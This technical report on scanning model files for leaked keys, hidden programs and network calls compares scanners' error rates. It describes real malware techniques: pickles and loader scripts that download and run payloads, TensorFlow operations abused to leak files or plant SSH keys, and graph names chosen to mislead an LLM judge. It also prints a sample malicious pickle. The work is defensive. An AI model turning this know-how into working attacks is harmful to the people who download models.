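Real weights give different numbers from random data. Ordinary bfloat16 weights can't produce AKIA, just as they can't produce "MZ", and they are extremely unlikely to produce a run of 16 base64 characters. Weights stored in 4 bits produce more false matches than random data, because two 4-bit values near the middle of the range often combine into the code for a letter. If these weights follow a bell curve, as assumed for executable signatures, a 40 GB file would contain more than 1,000 runs of 16 base64 characters. The scale factors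 between the weights would break up many of these runs but still leave far too many for a reviewer to check.

A team should scan tensor data only for patterns with a distinctive fixed part, such as a provider prefix followed by a long key, or the opening line of a private key. It should reserve entropy and password rules for text, which includes configuration files, notebooks, model cards, metadata and the strings inside pickles.

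A provider key in the middle of a tensor could be there by accident, because an array that a program creates without setting its values can contain data left over in the computer's memory.

### Common false alarms

Most false alarms in model folders come from a few sources:

- Documentation keys, such as Amazon's sample key, fit the provider's pattern exactly but open nothing. The scanner can keep a list of them and ignore exact matches.
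- Placeholders show users where to put their own key. Typical examples are `YOUR_API_KEY` and a real prefix followed by a row of x's.
- Hashes are as random as keys, so entropy can't separate the two. A Git commit hash usually has 40 hexadecimal characters and a SHA-256 checksum has 64. The name of the field is often the best clue.
- Tokenizer files contain enormous numbers of short strings, and some of these look like secrets.

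Tokenizers cause several kinds of false alarm. Some store each vocabulary entry in base64, where the word "organization" becomes `b3JnYW5pemF0aW9u`. That string has 16 characters and an entropy of 3.875, the same as `password12345678`. Others list each entry with its number, so a line such as `"password": 28712` looks like a password setting. Tokenizer settings also have fields called `pad_token` and `eos_token`, whose values mark padding and the end of a text. A rule that matches the word "token" followed by a value will flag them in almost every language model.

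Turning off the scan for tokenizer files would remove these alarms, but it would also hide any real key pasted into one. It is better to turn off only the general rules for those files and keep the provider patterns. For other files, a team can suppress individual false alarms by exact value and location.

### Secrets on model hubs

Gu and colleagues collected 972,546 public applications from three model-sharing sites, Hugging Face, Replicate and China's ModelScope, and scanned the text files in their repositories and container images for leaked secrets. They found 3,418 different hard-coded tokens in 4,846 applications, about 0.5% of the total. The most common were RSA private keys (662), keys for Alibaba's cloud service (145) and Hugging Face keys (125).

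Of the 3,418 tokens, 2,934 were in the source code of Hugging Face applications, although Hugging Face already runs TruffleHog on its repositories. Gu and colleagues conclude that the existing scan has significant gaps. They are probably right, but a token may still be public because its developer ignored a warning from TruffleHog. The study doesn't report how many of the tokens still worked. The study's detector, KeySentinel, had a precision of 91% when its developers tested it on other kinds of software. If that figure also holds for model hubs, about 300 of the tokens are false alarms.

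The 0.5% figure probably doesn't carry over to models, because these results concern hosted applications, not weight files. An application has far more ordinary code than a typical model folder, and its developer often needs keys for outside services.

No published study appears to measure how often weight files, model pickles or GGUF metadata contain secrets. Zhou and colleagues scanned 80 million files with their tool KeySentinel but excluded binary files. Ayrey's count covers datasets. *Leaking Secrets via AI Models*, a security vendor's article, reports secrets in model repositories from Fortune 500 companies, but it deals with the models' source code.

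Hugging Face's own scanning may not fill the gap. When Hugging Face announced its partnership with Truffle Security, TruffleHog's dedicated Hugging Face scanner didn't yet support LFS, the Git extension that stores large files such as weights. Hugging Face planned to adopt that scanner once it supported LFS, and advised users to keep running TruffleHog on their own repositories.

### Language models as secret detectors

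Several research groups have used language models to reduce false alarms. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) uses regular expressions to find candidate strings. A language model then classifies each candidate as a secret or not, based on the string and about 200 characters of surrounding code. The surrounding code matters because the same string could be a checksum in one file and a password in another.

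The test data came from *SecretBench* (2023), a collection of 97,479 labelled candidates from 818 GitHub repositories. Rahman and colleagues report results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. GPT-4o scored 0.84 without examples and 0.94 with several. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.985.

These scores overstate how accurate everyday scanning would be. Half of the strings in the GPT-4o test were real secrets, compared with only 15% of the candidates in the full collection. When given examples, GPT-4o had a precision of 93% and a recall of 95%, so it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless strings. At the same error rates, its precision on the full collection would be about 72%, meaning more than a quarter of its findings would be false alarms.

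Other tests also show weaker results under realistic conditions. The best fine-tuned models in *Secret Breach Prevention in Software Issue Reports* reached an F1 score of 0.94 on the benchmark, but the method scored 0.82 on 178 real repositories. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.41 for GPT-4 and 0.63 for o1, compared with 0.86 for KeySentinel, which combines 910 regular expressions with several filters. Gitleaks, a popular scanner, scored 0.37. Scores from different studies aren't directly comparable because each study used its own data. KeySentinel's developers also built the benchmark on which it scored highest. GPT-4o, GPT-4 and o1 all date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

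A language model is useful as a second step, to sort the strings that the patterns have found. The team should run it on its own computers, because sending candidates to a commercial service would give real keys to another company. Kenney and colleagues describe how a key in a prompt can end up in conversation histories and logs. None of these studies tested strings from model metadata or tokenizer files, so the team should first try the method on its own false alarms.

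### What to do about a real secret

If the secret belongs to the team, the team should revoke it so that the provider no longer accepts it, and then delete it from the file. Revoking comes first because somebody may already have a copy. If the file has never left the team, the team has time to set up a replacement key before revoking the old one. If the file has been public, the team should revoke the key immediately, even if some software stops working for a while.

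Many owners never revoke their leaked secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% of secrets leaked about four years earlier still worked when retested. GitGuardian sells secret detection, but independent results also suggest that owners often leave leaked keys active. After Demir and colleagues notified the owners of the websites in their study, the number of exposed keys fell by 50% within two weeks, but the number of working keys fell by only 26%. Nearly six months later, the number of exposed keys had risen from 706 to 1,019. The researchers think that developers had republished some of them by accident.

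Exposed credentials can be replaced without waiting for evidence of misuse. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their hosted applications. Kenney and colleagues recount that it advised affected users to replace their credentials, although the disclosure didn't establish that anyone had stolen or used all of them.

After revoking the key, the team should check the provider's access logs for unfamiliar activity since the file was first shared. It can then clean the file. For a pickle or GGUF file, the safest method is to remove the secret from the original object or settings and save the model again. Editing the bytes directly can break the file, because both formats usually store the length of each piece of text in front of it.

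The team then has to remove the secret from the repository's history, because a new commit without it leaves the old commits unchanged. They can rewrite the history, or publish a clean copy in a new repository and delete the old one. Both options change the commit hashes and the cleaned file's checksum, so anyone who pinned the old version needs the new values. The team should also look for copies in container images, backups and models derived from this one, then scan everything again. If the revoked key still turns up, it should fail its liveness check.

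If the secret is in somebody else's model, the team can't revoke it and should tell the publisher privately, without testing the key or posting it in a public discussion. The publisher may be hard to reach. Demir and colleagues sent 9,746 emails, and 58% bounced. When Gu and colleagues had no address for a developer, they asked for one in the application's public forum and sent the details by email. If the publisher doesn't respond, the provider that issued the key may be able to disable it.

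## Finding outbound network calls

Finally, the scanner searches for network indicators, such as addresses and calls to network libraries. Harmless models contain many addresses, so a scanner that weights every indicator equally will make a real attack hard to find among links to licences and research papers. It should rank each indicator by how close it comes to an actual connection.

### Ranking the evidence

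The weakest evidence is a URL or address in text. It shows only that somebody wrote the address into the file.

A reference to a network library is stronger evidence of an outbound call. If a Python file imports `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, its code can make network calls. But the import doesn't show whether the code uses the library or which server it would contact.

Even a real network operation can be harmless if it stays on the same computer. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) traced 12,973 model files as they loaded and flagged 86 for suspicious calls. Only 14 were malicious. The other 72 had opened a socket (a program's endpoint for network traffic) on the computer's own internal address and closed it immediately. A scanner should therefore rank internal addresses such as 127.0.0.1 and ::1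 below outside ones.

The strongest evidence is an instruction or graph operation that would open a connection to an outside server when the model loads or runs. Harmless models rarely do this during loading. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face and flagged any action outside a short list of expected ones. A manual check confirmed that all 23 flagged files were malicious. The sample left out files above 16 GiB and about 12% of the rest, which needed extra software, so some of those may be harmless files that open connections during loading.

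| Indicator | What it shows | What it leaves open | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL or address in text | Somebody wrote it into the file | Whether any software will use it | Record it |
| Reference to a network library | The code could connect | Whether it does, and to which server | Read the surrounding code |
| Instruction or operation that opens a connection | Running it would attempt a connection | What the server would send back | Stop the deployment |

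According to Promptfoo, ModelAudit looks for all three kinds. It searches for web, FTP, SSH and WebSocket addresses, numeric addresses, domain names and port numbers. It also checks for more than 50 network libraries and for calls such as `urlopen` and `socket.connect`. Another rule looks for names such as `beacon_url`, `callback_url` and `exfil_endpoint`. Those names are weak evidence, because an attacker can choose any name and `callback_url` is a common setting in ordinary web software.

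### A malicious pickle and a harmless licence link

Here is a slightly shortened `pickletools` listing of an invented 51-byte pickle. The number on the left is each instruction's position in the file.

```
 0: c  GLOBAL  'urllib.request urlopen'
24: (  MARK
25: S  STRING  'http://example.com/'
48: t  TUPLE
49: R  REDUCE
50: .  STOP
```

The instruction at byte 0 imports `urlopen`, a standard Python function that requests a web page. The remaining instructions call it with the URL at byte 25, just as the "hello world" pickle called `os.system`.

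- **Finding:** the pickle calls `urllib.request.urlopen` at byte 49, during loading, with the address `http://example.com/`.
- **Verdict:** stop the deployment.

This pickle would only fetch a page and return the server's response as the loaded object. But the request would reveal the user's IP address to the server and show that somebody had loaded the file. Loading a set of weights doesn't require fetching anything.

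Without the instructions from byte 24 to byte 49, the pickle would import `urlopen` and return it without calling it, which is second-level evidence. A reviewer should still look for Python code that calls whatever the pickle returns.

Newer versions of the pickle format are harder to read because they can put the module name and function name on the stack as two separate strings, which the STACK_GLOBAL opcode then combines. Several opcodes besides REDUCE can call a function or create an object. The scanner therefore has to track the stack to match each call with its function and arguments.

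Many malicious pickles make network connections through an operating system command, so they contain no reference to a network library. On Linux and macOS, pickle records `os.system` as `posix.system`, the name that appears in Chhabria's sample scan report. On Windows the module is `nt`, which Digregorio and colleagues found in three malicious models. A scanner needs all of these names on its list. It should also search the command for addresses and for download programs such as curl. The call is reason enough to reject the file, but if somebody has already loaded the model, the team can search its network logs for the address.

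The harmless example is a GGUF file with these two metadata entries:

```
general.license       apache-2.0
general.license.link  https://www.apache.org/licenses/LICENSE-2.0
```

- **Finding:** a URL in the standard field for a licence link, with no instruction that uses it.
- **Verdict:** no objection. The scanner records the URL and moves on.

Chhabria writes that GGUF metadata resembling suspicious strings caused some of the false alarms when Promptfoo tested ModelAudit. A scanner can avoid most of these by accepting ordinary web links in the standard link fields. It shouldn't skip the metadata entirely, because the metadata also contains the chat template.

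### Code in Keras, TorchScript, templates and Python files

Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a Lambda layer that can wrap any Python function as a step in the model. Newer .keras files store this function as compiled Python code encoded in base64, which a scanner can decode without running the function. Function names and text constants usually remain readable in compiled code, so a call to `urlopen` and the address passed to it would both be visible.

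A Lambda layer alone is weak evidence, because developers also use these layers for ordinary arithmetic. In a November 2024 scan report, Palo Alto Networks rated a Lambda layer that could run code "Suspicious" and reserved "Unsafe" for layers where its scanner had detected arbitrary code execution. Casey and colleagues note that Keras versions above 2.13 require the program that loads the model to define the layer's function. The code to check may therefore be in a Python file beside the model.

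Looking only for Lambda layers isn't enough. Digregorio and colleagues describe CVE-2025-1550, a vulnerability from early 2025 that let a .keras file run code during loading without a Lambda layer, even in Keras's safe mode. Weeks after its disclosure, some of Hugging Face's scanners still didn't flag files that exploited it. A better check reads the module and class names in the model's configuration and compares them with an allowlist of ordinary layers. The list shouldn't include everything in Keras, because later attacks misused Keras's own functions. One layer, TFSMLayer, loads a separate TensorFlow model, which needs its own scan.

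The source code in a TorchScript archive is in a restricted form of Python that can't import libraries such as `socket`. A scanner should look there for file operations and for custom operators, whose compiled code is in another file. The archives can also contain extra text files. Casey and colleagues put Python code in these files and in ONNX metadata, but it ran only because their loading script read and executed it. A network call in either place is therefore only text unless a script that comes with the model executes it.

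Chat templates can't normally open a connection either. They become dangerous when software processes them without restricting what they can reach. Promptfoo cites CVE-2024-34359, a flaw that exposed llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, to attack through malicious templates in GGUF files. ModelAudit searches templates for dangerous functions such as `eval`, `exec` and `import`. Ordinary templates don't need these, so their presence is strong evidence that a template is malicious. A plain URL in a template is usually part of the default instructions to the model.

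For Python files, the scanner should parse the source and list its imports and calls. Harmless scripts often use network libraries, for example to download the weights or a sample picture, so the reviewer has to check what the code does with the data it receives. Saving a picture is normal, but executing the received data is a reason to reject the model. Shell scripts and Windows batch files need the same check.

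A configuration file can also cause a download without containing a URL. In Hugging Face's library, the `auto_map` setting can point to Python code in a different repository when its value starts with that repository's name and two hyphens, followed by the name of the code. If the user has allowed custom code, the library downloads and runs it. The scanner should report any such reference, and the team should download and scan the second repository.

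### TensorFlow's own operations

TensorFlow is Google's machine-learning library. Its SavedModel format stores a model as a graph of operations that pass data to one another. The operations are part of TensorFlow, so a model can use them without including any Python code. Most do arithmetic, but some read or write files or communicate with other computers.

In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found 1,083 TensorFlow functions that remain in a saved model. They used 20 of them to build attacks that leaked a file, revealed the victim's IP address, ran code or gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and ModelScan detected none of the attacks. Digregorio and colleagues reproduced all four and observed the malicious behaviour while the models made predictions.

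Nabeel and Starov (2025) studied a later version, TensorFlow 2.18.0, in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, presented in September 2025 and published online in January 2026. They argue that malware needs to be able to read files, write files, send data over a network and receive it. A scanner can easily flag operations with obvious names, such as ReadFile and WriteFile. They looked for operations that can do the same things but have a different official purpose, such as debugging or printing.

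A language model did the search. It went through TensorFlow's source code one file at a time with four tools. One picked out the functions that survive saving, and another judged whether each could serve one of the four purposes. The other two searched TensorFlow's documentation and the web. The researchers then checked the results by hand, partly because the language model sometimes failed to write working example code. They list these operations as examples:

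| Class | Operation | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| File read | FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2 | Read a file to create a dataset |
| File read | InitializeTableFromTextFile | Read a file of keys and values |
| File write | SaveSlices | Write tensors to a file |
| File write | PrintV2 | Append text to a file |
| Network receive | rpc_client | Receive data from another computer |
| Network send | rpc_call | Send data to another computer |
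| Network send | DebugIdentity | Send data to another computer |

A single call can both send and receive data. In one of the study's two demonstrations, `rpc_call` sends a request and receives the malicious program in the reply, so a scanner should classify the call as both sending and receiving.

To detect misuse, Nabeel and Starov propose running ordinary scanners first and giving the graph of any model that passes to a language model. The language model works in three steps:

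1. It checks whether each operation could read a file, write a file, send data or receive data.
2. It looks for suspicious sequences, such as an operation that lists a folder, one that reads a file from it, and one that sends data out.
3. It decides whether the model is malicious and explains which sequence led to that decision.

The second step is the most useful, because a single file operation is often harmless. For example, a text model may use InitializeTableFromTextFile to load its vocabulary. The graph records which operation feeds which, so even a scanner without a language model can check whether a file's contents flow into a network operation.

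The study reports no results for this detector, such as the share of malicious models it caught or the number of harmless ones it flagged, so the detector remains a proposal. The two demonstrations are also a weak test of it, because both use `py_function`, an operation that calls Python code. Promptfoo's documentation lists such calls among ModelAudit's existing checks, so a simple rule might have flagged both. A saved graph doesn't include the Python code that `py_function` calls, so the demonstrations as printed probably wouldn't work on another computer.

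The proposal also extracts the graph by loading the model, but a static scanner should parse the file directly. If a language model then reads the graph, its verdict warrants some caution, because an attacker can choose the names in a graph and could use them to mislead the language model.

Until somebody tests such a detector, the practical choice is to allowlist ordinary operations and manually review everything else. A network operation in a model that should make predictions on one computer is a reason to stop the deployment. File writes are equally suspicious. In one of Zhu and colleagues' attacks, the model adds the attacker's key to the computer's list of authorized login keys, so the attacker can later connect from outside.

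### Why short domain patterns fail on tensor data

Suppose that a scanner looks for domain names by searching for one lower-case letter or digit followed by ".ai". There are 36 such letters and digits, and the other three characters are fixed. In 40 GB of random bytes, the expected number of matches is:

40,000,000,000 × (36/256) × (1/256)³ ≈ 335

About nine of these would spell x.ai, the real web address of the company xAI. Looking up each match to see whether the domain exists would therefore not remove all the false alarms. Longer patterns do much better:

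| Pattern | Expected matches in 40 GB of random bytes |
|---|---|
| `http://` | 0.0000006 |
| Four numbers with dots between them, such as 192.0.2.1 | 0.006 |
| One letter or digit, then `.com` | 1.3 |
| One letter or digit, then `.ai` | 335 |
| A colon and four digits, such as a port number | 364 |
| Two colons and a hexadecimal digit, as in short IPv6 addresses | 52,000 |

A rule that accepts any of the roughly 250 two-letter country endings would produce about 84,000 matches.

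Real weights give fewer matches for ".ai". Ordinary 16-bit weights give none, as with "MZ". Under the bell curves assumed for executable signatures, 40 GB of weights would contain about 4 matches at 32 bits and about 70 at 4 bits. Header checks reject a false ELF signature, but a domain name has no header, so the scanner can't confirm or reject these matches. It should therefore never run short domain patterns on tensor data. It can run the patterns for `http://` and full numeric addresses, although a URL among the weights is still only text.

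Domain patterns also produce false matches in text. The endings .py, .md and .sh belong to Paraguay, Moldova and Saint Helena, so `modeling.py`, `README.md` and `install.sh` all look like domain names. A version number with four parts, such as 12.4.5.8, looks like an IP address. In text, the scanner can require `http://` or `https://` before a domain, or look for domains only in the arguments of network calls and commands.

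### Malicious models that contacted a server

The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found in May 2026 relied on users to start the attack. Its model card was nearly identical to the original's but told them to run start.bat or loader.py. loader.py first printed fake training output. Then a function whose name suggested a checksum test turned off verification of security certificates, decoded a web address from base64, downloaded a short document from it and passed part of the document to PowerShell, the Windows command tool. The command downloaded more programs, the last of which stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

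A static scanner could have found the address even though it was encoded. The Base64 encoding of any text starting with `http` begins with `aHR0c`, so a scanner can search for that prefix, just as it can search for the prefix of an encoded Windows program. The function also fetched data from the internet and ran part of it as a command, which is enough to reject the repository even if the scanner misses the address.

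HiddenLayer found six more repositories from another account with almost the same loader.py. Five had GGUF in their names, but a safe model format doesn't protect someone who runs the loader.py that comes with it. HiddenLayer believes the attackers almost certainly inflated the first repository's download count, so a high count doesn't justify skipping the scan.

Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, which the security company last updated in July 2026, describes attacks that began as soon as somebody loaded a file. An account on Hugging Face offered several small PyTorch files with commands inside their pickles. Two of the files were 495 bytes long. Their commands downloaded a script from a numeric IP address and ran it without saving it to disk. The script then fetched a Linux program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

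The commands that Rapid7 quotes from those two files contain a numeric address and a port but no `http://`, so a scanner that searched only for complete URLs would miss the address. A third file downloaded the Linux program from the attacker's Hugging Face repository, and a scanner that allows every Hugging Face address would not flag that download. But the program was an ordinary ELF file, so a search of the repository for executables would have found it.

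Fixed numeric addresses turn up in several other cases. The fake Qwen2 model from March 2026 had one in plain text, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, although the account comes from a single researcher. The nine files in Casey and colleagues' study that opened a backdoor used the same code with different addresses. The samples in *Hugging Face*, a heise online news report, also connected to a fixed address. Numeric addresses in load-time code are therefore well worth searching for, though attackers who hide their addresses better are less likely to appear in such reports.

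### What static reading misses

A program can assemble an address while it runs, from pieces of text, a calculation or a setting on the user's computer. The scanner may then detect a network call but not its destination. An unknown destination should count against the model, because developers of legitimate code rarely have a reason to hide where it connects.

A static scan also can't inspect anything a server sends later. The fake Privacy Filter repository contained one encoded address, which led to a public text-sharing service where the attacker could replace the command without changing the checksums of the repository's files. The later stages used two more domains, one for downloads and one for the stolen data, and neither was in loader.py.

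Dynamic analysis can reveal some of these connections. Digregorio and colleagues recommend adding it to static scanning because it detects a connection however the attacker encoded it. But their tool opens model files with PyTorch, Keras or TensorFlow, so it wouldn't have run loader.py, which users started by hand. Their large test only loaded the models, so it would have missed connections that start during a prediction.

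The software that runs a model also makes network connections. Splunk's *Local LLM Framework DNS Query*, a rule for monitoring company networks, lists Ollama, LM Studio and GPT4All as programs that contact outside servers to download models, check for updates and report usage. These connections don't appear in the model's files, so a scan can't find them, but they can make a harmless model look suspicious in the network logs. To distinguish them from connections caused by the model, a team can run a trusted model in the same software with the same settings, record which servers the software contacts, and investigate any additional server that appears with the new model.

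## How often scanners are wrong

Scanners flag some harmless files and pass some malicious ones. Several research groups have measured both kinds of error, but only for malicious code in pickles. None of these studies tested how well a scanner finds a program in tensor data, a password in metadata or the address of an attacker's server. ModelAudit's package page lists detectors for all three but gives no error rates. A team that relies on a scanner to find any of these should therefore measure its accuracy itself, for example by planting harmless programs and made-up keys in copies of its own models.

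### Four scanners on 1,051 pickle files

Qin and colleagues tested ModelScan, picklescan, Fickling and their own scanner, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Coverage in the table is the share of files for which the scanner finished and gave a verdict. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files it flagged, and the false-negative rate is the share of malicious files it passed.

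| Scanner | Coverage | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 s |
| picklescan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 s |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 s |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 s |

The error rates count only completed scans, so a scanner that often fails to finish looks more accurate than it is. ModelScan passed 7 of the 83 malicious files it could scan, a false-negative rate of 8.4%, and gave no verdict on the other nine. If a company's software treats a missing verdict as a pass, 16 of the 92 malicious files get through, or 17%. Under the same rule, Picklescan would let through at least seven, despite its false-negative rate of 0%, and Fickling would let through ten.

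DITTO made far fewer mistakes than the others. It works in four steps:

1. It opens the file with the loading function that the user would normally call, such as PyTorch's, so that the framework itself locates the pickle.
2. It intercepts the pickle before it runs and goes through the opcodes one by one. When an opcode would import, call or change anything outside a list of safe names, DITTO records the step without carrying it out.
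3. It discards the routine steps. On average, 404 of 2,995 remain.
4. A language model reads the remaining steps and judges whether they rebuild a model or attack the user.

DITTO reduced the record of one malicious file from 258 steps to two. In those two steps, the pickle imported Python's `eval` function, which executes text as code, and passed it a string of code. When the language model was given complete records instead of reduced ones, false alarms rose from 7 to 50.

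DITTO uses the framework's own code to open the untrusted file, so it is not a purely static scanner. It should run in an isolated environment in case the file exploits a flaw in that code. By default, DITTO also sends the remaining steps to a hosted language model, which may rule it out for confidential models.

Qin and colleagues built both DITTO and the benchmark, so the comparison may favour their tool. They made nine of the malicious files themselves to test weaknesses in existing scanners. They also had the final say on which files counted as malicious, and moved one file from the malicious group to the harmless one after inspecting it and running it in a sandbox.

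DITTO's accuracy also depends on the language model:

| Language model | False alarms (959 harmless files) | Missed (92 malicious files) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the default | 7 on average | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 3 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0 |

The 24 files that GPT-4.1 nano passed were demonstrations of an attack, such as a pickle that runs a command to print a message. They would have done no damage, but a security team would want to know about them because the same instructions could run any command. Anyone who uses DITTO should test it again whenever the language model changes, including when a hosting company replaces the version it runs.

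With the default language model, DITTO produced 20 false alarms over three runs. In seven of them, the language model described the file's behaviour as harmless but labelled the file malicious, a contradiction that a reviewer can spot quickly by reading the explanation. In the other 13, the recorded steps didn't contain enough information to show that the file was harmless.

In a smaller experiment, *Detecting AI Pickling*, Nice (2026) asked whether a company could rely on static scanning to certify outside models for its internal registry. Nice scanned clean and deliberately poisoned files, saved in three ways, with Fickling, ModelScan, picklescan and `pickletools`. Some tools flagged too many clean models, while others missed poisoned files in particular formats. Nice concluded that a pass-or-fail rule based on a single tool is brittle.

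### Why harmless YOLO models look dangerous

The false alarm that Qin and colleagues discuss most comes from `getattr`, a built-in Python function that fetches part of an object by name. YOLO11 is a model that finds objects in images. When a YOLO11 file loads, its pickle calls `getattr` to fetch the `forward` method, which does the calculation, from a component called Detect. This is a normal part of rebuilding the model, but an attacker can use `getattr` to fetch something dangerous, so ModelScan, picklescan and Fickling all flag it.

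A reviewer therefore can't reach a verdict from the function's name alone. They have to see which object the pickle passes to `getattr`, which attribute it retrieves, and what it does with the result. Picklescan and ModelScan report a dangerous import but not these details, which the reviewer has to find with a tool such as `pickletools`. Fickling shows much more of the pickle's structure, but the important lines are easy to miss among the routine ones.

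Other ordinary functions cause the same problem. All three scanners flagged a weather-forecasting model because it used `functools.partial`, which creates a version of a function with some of its inputs already filled in. They also flagged a model that referred to a small utility for adding up numbers.

Hugging Face's public labels include these false alarms because the site uses picklescan. Of the 8,859 files with a valid result in Qin and colleagues' survey of popular repositories, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models.

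This doesn't mean users can ignore the "unsafe" label. The survey covered only popular repositories, where other users may already have noticed and reported malicious files. The researchers also didn't inspect the files labelled "safe" or "caution", so the survey can't show how many of those files were malicious.

The researchers also inspected the 685 pickle files without a valid result, about 7% of the total, and found no malicious code. Still, anyone downloading from Hugging Face should check that the file has a result before treating the absence of a warning as a good sign.

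### Denylists and allowlists

ModelScan relies mainly on a denylist, a list of dangerous functions. It flags a file that refers to one of them and passes everything else. Fickling uses an allowlist, passing known functions and flagging the rest. Picklescan combines the two methods.

A denylist misses a malicious file that uses an unlisted function. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that a complete denylist is impossible, because it would have to cover the dangerous functions in virtually every Python library. An allowlist wrongly flags harmless models that use unlisted functions, and software updates keep creating new cases. Chhabria notes that the same scikit-learn model produces different instructions depending on the library that saves it. An allowlist that works with Python 3.10 may flag clean models saved with Python 3.13.

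Kellas and colleagues compared both approaches on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. Two of the four tools they tested are restricted loaders. For these, a false positive is a harmless model that didn't load or work properly.

| Tool | Method | False positives | Missed malicious models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist, without loading the model | 16 (6.3%) | 9 (10.7%) |
| ModelTracer | Denylist of actions recorded during loading | 0 | 40 (47.6%) |
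| PyTorch's restricted loader | One allowlist for all models | 95 (37.7%) | 0 |
| PickleBall | A separate allowlist for each library | 51 (20.2%) | 0 |

Both allowlists stopped every malicious model, and both denylists missed some. Five of ModelScan's nine misses used functions that weren't on its list. ModelTracer raises an alert only for four kinds of request to the operating system, which don't include reading or writing a file. (Kellas and colleagues write in one place that ModelScan had no false positives, but their results table gives 16.)

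PickleBall, the researchers' own tool, reads the source code of the library a model was made for, works out which functions the library's models need when they load, and allows only those. The analysis takes a median of 14 seconds per library. The user has to know which library a model belongs to, and the researchers had to adjust the source code of 5 of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

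An allowlist made for a specific library can still block that library's models. PickleBall rejected 36 of 51 models from the newer YOLO library and 8 of 12 from an older one. Many of these rejections came from inconsistent names. For example, the allowlist contained `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, but the same component appeared in the model file as `models.common.Conv`.

Trail of Bits considers an import safe only if it can't run code, read or change parts of objects, import anything else, or start loading another pickle. `getattr` reads parts of objects, so it doesn't qualify. A scanner that follows these rules will flag YOLO models however long its allowlist becomes. To clear them, it would have to look at how the pickle uses `getattr`, as DITTO does.

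*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) replaced the lists with a classifier trained on features of harmless and malicious pickles. On 727 files from Hugging Face, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.90, while existing scanners scored between 0.07 and 0.63. Like DITTO and PickleBall, it beat the other scanners in a test run by its own developers.

### Why the same scanner gets different rates

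A false-positive rate describes a scanner together with the files somebody tested it on. ModelScan's results for three groups of harmless files show how much the files matter:

| Harmless files | Completed scans | Flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle files without a Hugging Face result | 476 | 0 | 0% |
| Files that Hugging Face labelled "unsafe" | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Harmless models in the PickleBall study | 252 | 16 | 6.3% |

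Together, these come to 37 false alarms in 749 files, or 4.9%, the same rate that Qin and colleagues report for their whole benchmark, which includes all three groups. If they had found 100 harmless files labeled "unsafe" instead of 21, ModelScan's overall rate would have been about 14%, without any change in the scanner.

The mix of libraries also affects the false-alarm rate. In Kellas and colleagues' test, all 95 harmless models that PyTorch's restricted loader blocked came from four libraries, two of them for YOLO. It blocked every model from those four and none from the other 12. A team's false-alarm rate could therefore range from zero, if it uses only sentence-comparison models, to 100%, if it uses only YOLO models. The loader's rate was 37.7% in this test, well above the 15.4% in the same researchers' survey of popular repositories, partly because the test included so many YOLO models.

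Error rates also depend on what counts as an alarm. Qin and colleagues count two attacks as detected by picklescan even though it reported only an unknown import, so they evidently included milder warnings. On Hugging Face, "caution" and "unsafe" labels together cover 34% of the scanned files, while "unsafe" alone covers 0.2%. A team that blocks only "unsafe" files will have far fewer false alarms than the 28.7% in the benchmark. But the false-negative rate of 0% would no longer apply, because attacks that trigger only a milder warning would get through.

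The two studies can't confirm each other's results, because Qin and colleagues took 336 of their 1,051 files, including 83 of the 92 malicious ones, from Kellas and colleagues. Most of those 83 were collected because earlier scanners had found them on Hugging Face, and the collection can't include malicious files that no scanner has ever detected. The true false-negative rates are therefore probably higher, especially against attackers who check their files with public scanners before uploading them.

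### Accuracy figures from scanner makers

Trail of Bits reports that Fickling passed 99% of safe files and caught 100% of malicious ones, but Qin and colleagues found that it flagged 99.5% of harmless files. The results probably differ because the two tests used different allowlists. Qin and colleagues attribute the false alarms to Fickling's default list, which permits only a few basic Python types. Trail of Bits built a larger list for machine learning from the imports in 3,000 popular pickle files, but users have to turn it on.

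A team that uses Fickling on models should therefore turn on the machine-learning list, but it shouldn't count on a false-positive rate of 1%. Trail of Bits doesn't state whether its clean test files were different from the 3,000 it used to build the list. It made the malicious test files by inserting attacks into clean ones, so they may not represent the attacks people actually upload.

Chhabria makes a stronger claim for Promptfoo's ModelAudit, writing that the company tested it on thousands of real models "with zero false positives". The detailed account later in the article supports a narrower claim. Promptfoo scanned more than 1,000 models in 14 formats, corrected false alarms over several rounds, and then had none in a final run of 100 models. After adding more formats, it tested over 200 more models, also without false alarms.

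A run of 100 models is too small to show that false alarms are rare. If ModelAudit wrongly flagged 3% of harmless models, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 of them without a mistake:

0.97^100 ≈ 0.048

By the usual rule of thumb, a scanner that makes no errors in n tests could still have an error rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is 3% for 100 models and 1% for 300. If the 100 models were spread evenly over 14 formats, each format had only about seven, and seven tests without a false positive are compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 35% for that format.

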